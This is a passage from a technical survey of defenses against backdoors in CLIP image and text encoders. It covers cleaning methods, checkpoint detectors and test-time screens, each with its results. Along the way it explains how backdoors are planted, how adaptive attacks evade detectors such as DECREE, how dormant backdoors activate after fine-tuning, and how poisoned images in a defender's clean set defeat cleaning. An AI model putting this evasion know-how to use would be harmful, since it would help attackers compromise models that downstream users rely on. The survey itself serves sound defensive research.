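The main loss term pulls the altered image $\tilde x$ towards the text of the suspected target. Three other terms keep its embedding near the original image's, keep the two images visually similar, and keep the mask small. The substitutes worked on 76% to 91% of images, depending on the attack.

In the third step, InverTune measures how much the substitute trigger changes each layer's average activation $\mu$, relative to its usual size:

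$$\text{diff}=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{triggered}}\|_2}{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

It selects layers more than one standard deviation above the mean, divides each layer's neurons into two clusters by how strongly they respond, and retrains only the more responsive cluster. One loss term trains these neurons to respond similarly to clean and triggered images, and a second preserves the model's similarity scores on clean images. This step needs only 64 clean images, but the whole procedure uses 50,000.

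On ResNet-50, InverTune cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The other five attacks then succeeded about 1% of the time or less. When Sun and colleagues skipped the second step and tuned the neurons against the first patch, the six attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on average, so the first patch identifies the target but is a poor substitute for the trigger.

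### When InverTune picks the wrong target

Every later step depends on the first step identifying the right target. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GARD* with a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "banana". With the original trigger, a small patch, InverTune's search correctly identified "banana", which received 76% of the predictions. When the researchers replaced the patch with an optimized perturbation spread over the whole image and changed nothing else, InverTune selected "screen" instead, with 73% of the predictions.

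Cleaning with the wrong target lowered the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 72.6%. When the researchers gave InverTune the correct target, "banana", in an oracle test, the rate fell to 3.5% with the same clean accuracy. The later steps could handle the new trigger, so most of the failure came from misidentifying the target.

InverTune made a similar error with BadVision, an attack that trains the image encoder to respond to a nearly invisible perturbation of the whole image. It identified the target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack still worked 55.7% of the time after cleaning.

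A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't always cause this failure. Sun and colleagues found the right target for Blended, SIG and WaNet, which also alter the whole image. Both failures involved perturbations optimized against the model, so how the attacker made the trigger may matter as much as how much of the image it covers.

### GARD: probing without guessing the target

GARD (Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense) avoids this problem by not looking for a target. For each clean image $x$, it searches for two changes that move the embedding $f(x)$ as far as possible in any direction:

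$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\big]$$

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\cos(f(\mathcal P(x,p)),f(x))\big]$$

The global probe $\delta$ may change every pixel, but it can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The local probe $p$ replaces a 32-by-32-pixel square in the middle of the image and may use any colours. This replacement is written $\mathcal P(x,p)$. GARD runs six optimization steps for each probe.

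The two probes expose different backdoors. On 256 images, optimizing the global probe raised the probability of BadVision's target by 30.6 percentage points, while the local probe raised it by 0.03. The local probe raised the probability of BadCLIP's target by 3.4 points, and the global probe raised it by 0.1. BadCLIP's real trigger is a 16-by-16 patch in the bottom right corner, so the local probe doesn't have to match the trigger's size or position.

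GARD then trains the encoder to give the altered images their original embeddings. For a batch of $B$ images, the loss for the global probe ($q=g$) or the local one ($q=p$) is

$$L_q=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x_i^q),\text{sg}[f(x_i)]\big)\Big]$$

The operator sg, for "stop gradient", treats the clean embedding as a fixed reference, so that this loss moves the altered image's embedding towards the clean one and not the reverse. The full loss also includes the ordinary contrastive loss on clean pairs:

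$$L_{\text{GARD}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,L_g+0.8\,L_p$$

GARD recomputes the probes throughout training, so it keeps looking for whatever sensitivity remains.

### How GARD compares with the other cleaning methods

Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on two encoders. GARD used 20,000 labelled ImageNet images, 20 per category, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by the category name. InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images, and CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 pairs from CC3M. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-B/32, in percent.

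| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9 / 60.0 | 31.5 / 54.9 | 41.2 / 54.7 | 6.1 / 57.3 | 0.1 / 59.4 |
| Blended | 99.9 / 60.2 | 0.1 / 54.9 | 0.1 / 51.6 | 2.0 / 58.3 | 0.0 / 59.2 |
| SIG | 99.6 / 60.1 | 8.0 / 55.2 | 43.2 / 54.8 | 9.9 / 58.6 | 0.9 / 57.6 |
| BadEncoder | 99.4 / 62.9 | 0.0 / 55.3 | 0.1 / 51.6 | 0.5 / 58.6 | 0.1 / 61.7 |
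| BadCLIP | 99.9 / 60.6 | 77.5 / 54.8 | 19.6 / 53.7 | 4.7 / 58.0 | 0.8 / 61.0 |
| BadVision | 99.6 / 61.3 | 18.4 / 55.0 | 11.8 / 51.9 | 55.7 / 57.2 | 0.6 / 60.4 |

GARD also cut the success rate of every attack on ResNet-50 to below 0.5%, so all 12 combinations ended below 1%. PAR did nearly as well on that encoder, leaving at most 2.5%, and GARD's main advantage was higher accuracy (53% to 56%, against 49% to 50% for PAR). GARD still lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to six points compared with no cleaning.

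Part of GARD's lead in accuracy comes from its data, because it trains on images from the same ImageNet categories used in the test. Fine-tuning on these images with the contrastive loss alone raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by about two points. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 images, BadNets, BadCLIP and BadVision all kept success rates above 77% after CleanCLIP or PAR. If CleanCLIP and PAR still ran for ten epochs, they took one twenty-fifth as many training steps as before, so the comparison can't show whether the attacks survived because of too little data or too little training.

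The results for caption retrieval are slightly weaker. In this test, GARD used 20,000 CC3M pairs and left attack success rates of 2.6% for SIG and 1.9% for BadCLIP. Clean retrieval accuracy on the model backdoored with SIG fell from 81.1% to 73.5%, a larger drop than with any other method.

Removing parts of the loss confirmed that GARD needs both probes. These are the attack success rates and accuracies on ViT-B/32:

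| Training | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 99.9 / 62.7 | 73.9 / 63.4 |
| With the local probe | 0.3 / 62.2 | 36.6 / 62.8 |
| With the global probe | 99.8 / 62.0 | 1.0 / 60.7 |
| With both | 0.8 / 61.0 | 0.6 / 60.4 |

GARD resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make models resist small malicious changes to an image. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training with only a global perturbation, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 76.6% of the time on ResNet-50.

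On one RTX 4090 graphics card, GARD took 43 minutes, InverTune 93, PAR 148 and CleanCLIP 215. The times reflect the different amounts of data the methods used. InverTune spent 74 of its 93 minutes on the patch used to identify the target.

The group also designed two attacks against GARD. One simulated GARD's cleaning during the attacker's training and rewarded backdoors that survived it. The other made the model less sensitive to GARD's probes. GARD reduced both to below 1%, but the first attack simulated only two cleaning updates at a time, whereas a real run has about 3,100. An attacker with more resources could simulate far more.

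### GARD depends on clean data

After cleaning with 10,000 images instead of 20,000, BadVision still succeeded 15.9% of the time, and with 1,000 it succeeded 87.6% of the time. BadCLIP was easier to remove, succeeding 14.6% of the time after cleaning with 1,000 images. The defender doesn't need clean examples of the target category, since BadCLIP succeeded only 0.03% of the time when all 20 mushroom images were removed from the cleaning set.

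Contamination of the clean data is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues added images with BadCLIP's trigger and the target's label to the 20,000 clean images. One such image raised the attack's success rate after cleaning from 0.8% to 19%, two raised it to 69%, and 20 raised it to 99%. Clean accuracy stayed near 60% throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the failure.

Checking all 20,000 images by hand would take only about 28 hours at five seconds each, but reviewers could still miss a faint trigger on a correctly labelled image.

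### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

A defender can also look for the backdoor in the model's weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses a task vector, the model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the model gives it the new skill, and subtracting the vector tends to remove that skill.

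Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model, with weights $\theta_b$, on a small set of triggered images captioned with the attacker's target. If the new weights are $\theta_{b+t}$, the estimated trigger vector and the cleaned weights are

$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau_t$$

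Suppose two of the model's weights are 2.0 and 1.0, and the extra training changes them to 2.1 and 1.4. The trigger vector is then (0.1, 0.4), and subtracting it with $\alpha=2$ gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The defender chooses $\alpha$ by trying several values on validation images.

This works only if the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities lie in largely separate directions in weight space. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by splitting the weight changes into a clean part and a triggered part. Each part had little effect on how the model handled the other part's images over a wide range of scales.

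If the defender has the real trigger, 1,500 triggered pairs are enough. A defender might have it after someone discovers an attack, but usually has to reconstruct it. To do this, the group used DECREE, a detector that searches for a small pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. They stamped the pattern on clean images, took the model's most common prediction as the target, and built the fine-tuning set from this pattern and target.

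The reconstructed trigger only approximates the real one, so TBAR keeps increasing $\alpha$ for a while after the reconstructed trigger stops working, unless clean accuracy falls below a set limit. The table gives attack success and ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for the larger ViT-L/14 encoder.

| Trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
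| Patch | 99.9 / 74.9 | 1.4 / 69.0 | 0.1 / 74.2 | 15.3 / 74.3 |
| Blended | 99.9 / 74.8 | 0.3 / 69.3 | 0.2 / 74.3 | 1.2 / 73.7 |
| WaNet | 99.8 / 74.8 | 0.1 / 70.6 | 0.2 / 74.1 | 0.0 / 74.4 |
| BadCLIP | 100.0 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 70.6 | 0.1 / 72.7 | no result |

TBAR preserves accuracy much better than CleanCLIP, including on other tasks. After a patch backdoor was removed from ViT-B/32, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, was about 64% with TBAR using the real trigger and 48% with CleanCLIP. There is no reconstructed-trigger result for the BadCLIP backdoor because DECREE doesn't detect it.

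Reconstruction can also point to the wrong target. For a SIG backdoor aimed at "banana", the backdoored model classified images with DECREE's pattern as "television", and so did a clean CLIP model. The group found the real target only by comparing the two models' scores to see which category had gained most. This comparison requires a clean copy of the same model, which a defender could often use instead of the backdoored one.

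### Repair through prompts and individual components

Two other methods leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small number of extra vectors. In Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning, Kong and colleagues replace the words around each category name, such as "a photo of a", with four learned vectors. For each clean image, they search for a perturbation that moves it towards the wrong category that the model ranks highest. They then train the vectors so that the perturbed image still matches its correct category.

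With 16 images per ImageNet category, this repair cut the average success rate of seven attacks on ResNet-50 from 85.2% to 0.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an image with the trigger still gets the attacker's embedding. The repair therefore protects a classifier that uses the learned prompts, but not a new classifier trained on the image embeddings or another model connected to the encoder.

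*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also describes repairing models with learned prompts by fine-tuning them on correctly labeled images that contain a reconstructed trigger.

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) inserts learned vectors, amounting to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters, into the later layers of the image encoder. One loss trains the model to classify clean images correctly, and another pushes its internal features away from those of the backdoored model. The aim is to keep only the features needed for classification.

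Unlike the other methods here, this one doesn't search for a trigger. Like PAR, it moves the model away from its poisoned version. It cut the BadCLIP attack's success rate from 99.8% to 2.8%, whereas CleanCLIP left it at 89.7%. Since the training keeps what helps with one set of categories, the repaired model may lose some of CLIP's ability to handle others.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split an image's embedding into contributions from the encoder's components. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and most of the affected heads were in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected multi-layer perceptrons in several late layers. These perceptrons process each position separately. These results fit GARD's finding that the two kinds of trigger need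 different probes.

He and colleagues use this to repair the output of affected heads while the model is running, or to reject images that affect too many heads. InverTune located BadCLIP's backdoor elsewhere, in the fourth and fifth of ViT-B/32's twelve blocks. The methods use different measures, since InverTune looks for large relative changes inside the network and He's group measures contributions to the final embedding. Neither result shows that retraining one small part of the encoder would remove every backdoor.

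### Attacks missing from the tests

GARD, InverTune, TBAR and the two prompt-tuning methods were not tested against BadCLIP++, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed to persist when a victim retrains the model. GARD's success against BadCLIP is encouraging, but it is little evidence that GARD would work against such a backdoor. GARD was also not tested against WaNet or label-consistent poisoning.

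*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the C² Attack, which adds no pattern to the image and uses as its trigger a concept the model already recognizes. GARD relies on unaltered images having trustworthy embeddings. If the defender's clean images show the trigger concept, their embeddings may already be wrong, and GARD would train the model to preserve them.

All of these searches look for triggers in images. *Beyond Native Success* includes BadTextTower, a backdoor in the text encoder. When the audit swapped encoders between clean and poisoned models, the attack scored 0.99 with the poisoned text encoder and a clean image encoder, and 0.001 with the reverse pairing. GARD's probes never alter the text, so they would not find a trigger phrase.

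## Testing whether a downloaded encoder contains a backdoor

Cleaning can lower a model's accuracy even if it never had a backdoor, so it helps to test a downloaded checkpoint first. The user has the weights and perhaps a few clean images or captions, but not the training data, the trigger or the target. Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal a backdoor, so the tests below look for unusual behaviour that backdoor training tends to cause.

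### Why tests for classifiers miss backdoored encoders

Neural Cleanse, a standard backdoor test for classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to a given category, for each category in turn. A category that needs a much smaller patch than the others is probably an attacker's target. An image encoder outputs a vector rather than a category, so Neural Cleanse has no list of targets to try.

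A user could train a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and test the classifier for a backdoor. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor gives triggered images embeddings similar to those of the house number "one". With a classifier for house numbers, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18, above its threshold of 2. With classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, the index was only 1.23 and 1.49. Neither of these classifiers had a category for the attacker's target, so a user would have had to guess the target beforehand to choose a classifier that included it.

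Some attacks also spread out the embeddings of triggered images so that they stand out less. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that a newer classifier test detected one such attack only 4% of the time, and that an improved version of the test detected it 60% of the time.

### DECREE: searching for a pattern that makes all images alike

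Feng's group developed DECREE, which tests the encoder directly and can be used without knowing the target. If a trigger works on every image, it must give very different images nearly the same embedding. The group measured this on 1,024 small photographs. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

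As in InverTune, a mask $a$ sets how strongly, from 0 to 1, a pattern $t$ covers each pixel. DECREE starts with a random pattern, adds it to a batch of $N$ clean images, computes the embeddings $f(\tilde x)$ of the altered images, and adjusts the pattern and mask to solve

$$\min_{a,t}\|a\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(\tilde x_p),f(\tilde x_q)\big)>0.99$$

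The search therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the images almost indistinguishable to the encoder. A clean encoder needs a large pattern, because the pattern has to hide much of what distinguishes the images. For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, write the score as

$$PL^1=\frac{\|a\|_1}{HW}$$

DECREE flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1. In a 224-by-224 image, an opaque 24-by-24 patch has a score of 0.011. An opaque square would need sides of about 71 pixels to reach the threshold.

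The images don't need labels and can come from a different dataset than the encoder's training data. Feng's group normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same score in a test on small encoders.

### What a trigger does inside the text encoder

DECREE only searches for triggers in images. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, a test for text encoders. Trying every possible trigger phrase isn't feasible, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens can form more than 100 trillion three-token phrases.

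The group first studied how a trigger affects the encoder's attention. A text encoder keeps a vector for each token, and its attention layers update each vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. In a clean model, most of the weight goes to a marker at the start of the text, but a backdoored model shifts most of it to the trigger. In the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, the tokens for "man" and "glasses" both receive mostly the trigger's information, so their vectors become alike.

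Wang's group calls this feature assimilation. They measure it as the average cosine similarity between the output vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a prompt's tokens:

$$\text{Sim}_X=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

The similarity was typically around 0.8 for triggered prompts and clearly lower for ordinary ones. During backdoor training, it rose almost in step with the shift in attention. The group also proves a link between the two, but the proof assumes that attention is more concentrated in triggered prompts, so it doesn't explain why backdoor training concentrates attention.

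AMDET doesn't reconstruct the trigger phrase. It inserts an adjustable vector $v$ after the start marker in 4,000 ordinary prompts and minimizes

$$L(v)=-A(v)+\lambda D(v)+\gamma R(v)$$

$A$ measures the similarity among each prompt's tokens, and $D$ measures the similarity between the prompt's embeddings with and without $v$. $R$ compares the suspect model's embedding of the altered prompt with the embedding from a reference model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. The search thus favours a vector that makes the tokens alike, changes the prompt's meaning and affects the suspect model differently from the reference.

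AMDET needs a clean reference model from the same family as the suspect model. In tests without $R$, it detected none of the backdoored models. A user without a trusted model from that family therefore can't rely on this method.

### Separating planted backdoors from natural ones

The same search can succeed on a clean model. In OpenAI's own CLIP text encoder, it found a vector that made Stable Diffusion draw nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. Wang's group calls this a natural backdoor feature and compares it to the perturbations that can fool ordinary image classifiers.

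To separate the two cases, AMDET moves $v$ slightly in two perpendicular directions and records how the loss changes. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural feature. AMDET computes the curvature at many points on this surface and flags the model only if at least 80% of the values are positive, meaning that the surface mostly curves upwards. It also requires a token similarity above 0.8 in 99% of test prompts and an embedding more than 90 degrees from the original in 95% of them.

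The group attributes the bowl in the loss to the attacker's training, which optimized the model's response to the trigger. They argue that in a clean model, the vector the search finds need not lie at a minimum. This explains the difference only partly, because AMDET minimizes the same loss on clean and backdoored models.

### CLIP-Inspector: testing prompt-tuned models

A backdoor can also leave both encoders unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* considers a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's categories by prompt tuning. The provider trains only a small network that computes the learned prompt vectors from each image. A malicious provider can train this network so that a trigger barely changes the image's embedding but shifts the captions' embeddings so that the target category matches the image best. DECREE would not detect this backdoor, because the image encoder is clean.

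A prompt-tuned model has a list of categories, so CLIP-Inspector can test each one. InverTune also searches for a target, but it assumes that the model has a backdoor. For category $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that gives $c$ the largest lead over its strongest competitor:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

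Here $\ell_k$ is the similarity between the image and the caption for category $k$. The set $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate categories. An outside auditor can use these out-of-distribution images without access to the company's data, and the backdoor usually works on them too.

Unrelated images are more convenient, but images from the company's own dataset work slightly better. In tests on one attack, the reconstructed triggers succeeded 98.6% of the time with the company's images and 95.3% with unrelated ones. With only 100 unrelated images, success fell to 60%.

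After 32 optimization steps per category, CLIP-Inspector measures how often $\delta$ works on other images and how low the loss became during the search. It expresses both as standard scores, the number of standard deviations from the average category, and combines them:

$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It then standardizes these values again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. This rule alone could produce many false alarms. If the scores of 50 categories in a clean model followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 about two times in three. In one experiment, the developers also ignored a reconstructed trigger because it worked less than half the time. If they did this throughout, it could have prevented most of these false alarms.

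The reconstructed trigger is also useful for repair. Averaged over five attacks, fine-tuning the small network on correctly labelled images with this trigger cut the attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% without lowering accuracy. Most of the improvement came from finding the right trigger, since the rate was still 64.6% after fine-tuning on clean images, 52.7% after adding random noise, and 47.0% after using a trigger reconstructed for the wrong category.

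### How often the tests are wrong

The table compares the main results. The AMDET counts follow from the published precision and recall, assuming each setting has the same number of clean models.

| Test | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 | 15–20 seconds for small encoders |
| AMDET, CLIP and LongCLIP | 1,125 of 1,200 | 156 of 1,200 | about 4–6 minutes |
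| AMDET, SigLIP | 475 of 600 | 0 of 600 | about 6 minutes |
| CLIP-Inspector | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | under an hour for 50 categories |

Overall accuracy was about 99% for DECREE, 90% for AMDET and 94% for CLIP-Inspector. These figures don't show which test is best, since each was evaluated on different attacks on different parts of the model. The backdoored encoders in DECREE's evaluation also all had strong backdoors. The three that DECREE missed had captions as their target, and triggered images may be less tightly clustered when several captions describe the target.

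The false alarm rates are uncertain. CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged one of ten clean models, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AMDET was tested on 1,800 clean models, but all were fine-tuned copies of three base models, so the results are weak evidence of its false alarm rate on unrelated models. Its precision was also lower in threshold experiments on CLIP, at 75.7% with the usual settings, compared with about 87% in the main test. If those experiments used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

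Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections when backdoors are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 downloaded checkpoints contains a backdoor. At the measured rates, testing them all would produce about 18 false alarms with DECREE, 100 with CLIP-Inspector and 130 with AMDET on CLIP, and at most one real detection.

CLIP-Inspector's test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because its list of 50 candidate categories always included the target. Searching 1,000 categories the same way could take up to 20 hours. CLIP-Inspector's errors occurred on aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where CLIP itself has trouble distinguishing some categories.

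### When a clean model behaves as if it had a backdoor

Natural backdoors, which no attacker planted, are common in ordinary classifiers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) proposes that natural backdoors may cause false alarms, and that detectors might therefore raise more false alarms on models that have more of these backdoors.

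Such an alarm doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, but it isn't false for a user who wants to know whether the model is safe, because an attacker who finds the same pattern can exploit it. AMDET's curvature check is designed to exclude natural features, so it is more useful for identifying a dishonest supplier than for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

Repeated web data, such as the birthday cakes in CC3M, makes the distinction harder. A model could learn an association from such data through the same training process as a planted backdoor, so its loss surface might look the same. Wang's group did not test this case.

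### Attacks that avoid the tests

DECREE searches for small patterns, so it can miss a trigger that covers the whole image. One such attack scored about 0.23, well above the threshold. Feng's group argued that whole-image triggers such as WaNet hardly work on self-supervised encoders, and measured a success rate of 10%. But the gap matters for CLIP, where Bansal and colleagues' WaNet attack succeeded 99% of the time.

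Feng's group also tried to evade DECREE by training the encoder to give triggered images less similar embeddings. This raised the score to 0.14 but cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%. Later attackers avoided this trade-off. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, trained encoders to react to the exact trigger but not to other perturbations, including those a detector might find. DECREE scored these encoders much like clean ones, although the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. *IPBA* (2025) describes another attack, which uses barely visible triggers. Its backdoored encoders all scored above DECREE's threshold.

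AMDET held up better in its own adaptive test. It still detected about 97% of the backdoored models when the attacker penalized token similarity during training, but the attacker did not try to disguise the curvature of the loss. The CLIP-Inspector paper tested ten models trained to ignore slightly altered versions of the trigger. This training cut the attack's average success from 99% to 64%. The paper reports detecting eight of the ten, but the reconstructed trigger for one of those eight worked only 32% of the time. That is below the paper's own 50% threshold, which would leave seven detections.

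A backdoor can also be inactive when the user tests the checkpoint. Jin's group prepared encoders whose backdoors become active when a user fine-tunes them on clean data, if the attacker has guessed the kind of task. In CLIP models fine-tuned to classify satellite images, the trigger's success rate rose from 6% to 60%. In ResNet-50 models, it rose from nearly zero to 87%, and DECREE flagged none of the five models before or after fine-tuning.

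Jin and colleagues also adapted CLIP-Inspector to this setting. It flagged all five CLIP models, and repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%. That is about the rate expected if the trigger had no effect, because the measure includes images that really show the target, one of 45 categories. They did not report how many clean models the adapted test would flag. The repaired models' accuracy suggests that they tested the models after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that CLIP-Inspector can find a dormant backdoor in the original download. A user who fine-tunes a checkpoint would need to test it again afterwards.

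## Detecting triggered images at test time

The tests for backdoored checkpoints and most of the cleaning methods need the model's weights. A company that sends its images to someone else's CLIP service doesn't have them. Other users have the weights but can't change a model that their other systems depend on. Both can still screen each incoming image and reject or repair the suspicious ones. (Triggered prompts for image generators need different checks.)

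Which screens a defender can use depends on their access to the model. If the model returns only a category, the defender can alter the image and check how the prediction changes. Three screens from research on ordinary classifiers work this way. STRIP lays other pictures over the image, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo applies many kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Most screens built for CLIP also need the embeddings. Niu, He and colleagues (2024) still count this as black-box access in *BDetCLIP*. A defender who has the model's weights can examine its internal computations. CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), measures how a vision-language model divides its attention between image and text, because triggers in such models draw attention away from the text.

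The compute needed per query depends mainly on how many altered copies of the image the encoder must process. BDetCLIP needs none, while BackdoorIDS needs about 190.

### BDetCLIP: changing the text

BDetCLIP keeps the image fixed and changes the text. A real photograph of a goldfish matches a detailed description of goldfish much better than it matches a caption full of irrelevant words. A trigger can move a street scene's embedding towards "goldfish", but the embedding doesn't reflect the fins and scales in the description. Niu's group found that the similarity scores of triggered images therefore change less than those of clean images when the text changes.

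For each category $c$, GPT-4 writes several sentences about visible features, and BDetCLIP averages their embeddings into one vector $D_c$. GPT-4 also writes a short unrelated sentence. BDetCLIP appends it to the usual caption, giving "a photo of a goldfish" followed by, for example, "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." The embedding of this unsuitable caption is $U_c$. For an image with embedding $I$, the score is

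$$\Omega=\sum_{c}\big[\cos(I,D_c)-\cos(I,U_c)\big]$$

The sum covers every category because the defender doesn't know the right one. BDetCLIP flags the image if $\Omega$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

The table uses three categories and two invented images, a clean photo of a dog and the same photo with a trigger for "banana". Each cell gives the image's similarity to the rich description, then to the unsuitable caption.

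| Image | Dog | Car | Banana | $\Omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Triggered | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.10, BDetCLIP flags only the triggered photo. On ImageNet, nearly all of the 1,000 terms concern categories the image doesn't show, so the score mostly measures whether the image is closer to descriptive text in general, not whether one description fits.

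Niu and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and tested the screens on 50,000 ImageNet images, 30% of them triggered. The table gives the AUC in percent. The first four rows are averages over three target categories, and the others are results for the target "banana" alone.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 63.2 | 73.9 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
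| Blended | 20.0 | 69.2 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| Label-consistent, patch | 71.4 | 72.0 | 86.4 | 96.7 |
| Label-consistent, blended | 21.0 | 74.7 | 94.4 | 97.5 |
| ISSBA | 35.1 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 92.7 |
| BadCLIP | 79.4 | 66.9 | 44.3 | 69.4 |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | 73.2 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 90.9 |
| Seconds per image | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

BDetCLIP is fast because it can compute the text embeddings in advance. Writing the texts for 101 food categories cost $2.50 with GPT-4 and $0.48 with GPT-4o.

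The signal is much weaker for BadCLIP, perhaps because its optimized trigger makes images react to the text more like real images of the target. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP did little to weaken this backdoor but made the triggered images much easier to detect. Only a defender who has the model's weights can combine fine-tuning with detection.

The length of the unrelated captions also matters. When Niu's group raised the limit from 10 words to 30, the AUC for one Blended attack fell from 88.7% to 64.4%.

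The group proposes setting the threshold at the lowest score among $n$ clean reference images. A new clean image from the same source has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring below all of them, so 1,000 reference images give a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The paper reports AUC but not the share of triggered images caught at that threshold, which could be much lower than the AUC suggests.

### The subspace method: checking nearby captions

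Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, also use text, but only text about the category the model predicts. A clean image of a banana lies close to "a photo of a banana" and to paraphrases of that caption. A triggered image lies close to the target caption, sometimes closer than a clean image of the target does, but further from the paraphrases. Song and colleagues call this shallow matching, because the backdoor has tied the trigger to particular words but not to the rest of their meaning.

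The method first takes the model's predicted caption and collects paraphrases, translations and versions in other fonts (presumably look-alike characters, since a text encoder reads characters and not their appearance). It fits a low-dimensional subspace to their embeddings. Within it, the method samples points that lie beyond the variants, in the direction leading away from the original caption. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are these points, the score is the image's average distance from them:

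$$d(I)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|I-z_i\|_2$$

The method flags an image as triggered if its average distance from the sampled points is large. Suppose a clean banana photo is 1.20 from the original caption and 1.22 from the sampled points on average, while a triggered image is 1.15 from the caption and 1.32 from the points. The triggered image is closer to the caption, so it would look like the better match if the caption were the only comparison. With a threshold of 1.27 on the average distance from the points, the method flags only the triggered image.

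Song and colleagues tested seven attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP model, including BadNets, WaNet and BadCLIP. The average detection AUC was 92.2% on ImageNet, compared with 68.6% for a check using one paraphrase. The 92.2% average fell to 87.3% on sketches and 85.8% on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. SIG was among the harder attacks to detect. The direction of sampling is essential, because sampling towards the original caption cut the AUC for WaNet from 93.1% to 24.6%.

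An attacker could try to make the match survive rewording by pairing the trigger with many wordings of the target caption. Carlini and Terzis already varied their captions, and the method reached 99.4% on their attack. If Song's version of the attack kept that variety, ordinary differences in wording don't evade the screen. Captions chosen to cover the defender's own paraphrases and translations would be a harder test.

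### DeDe: rebuilding the image from its embedding

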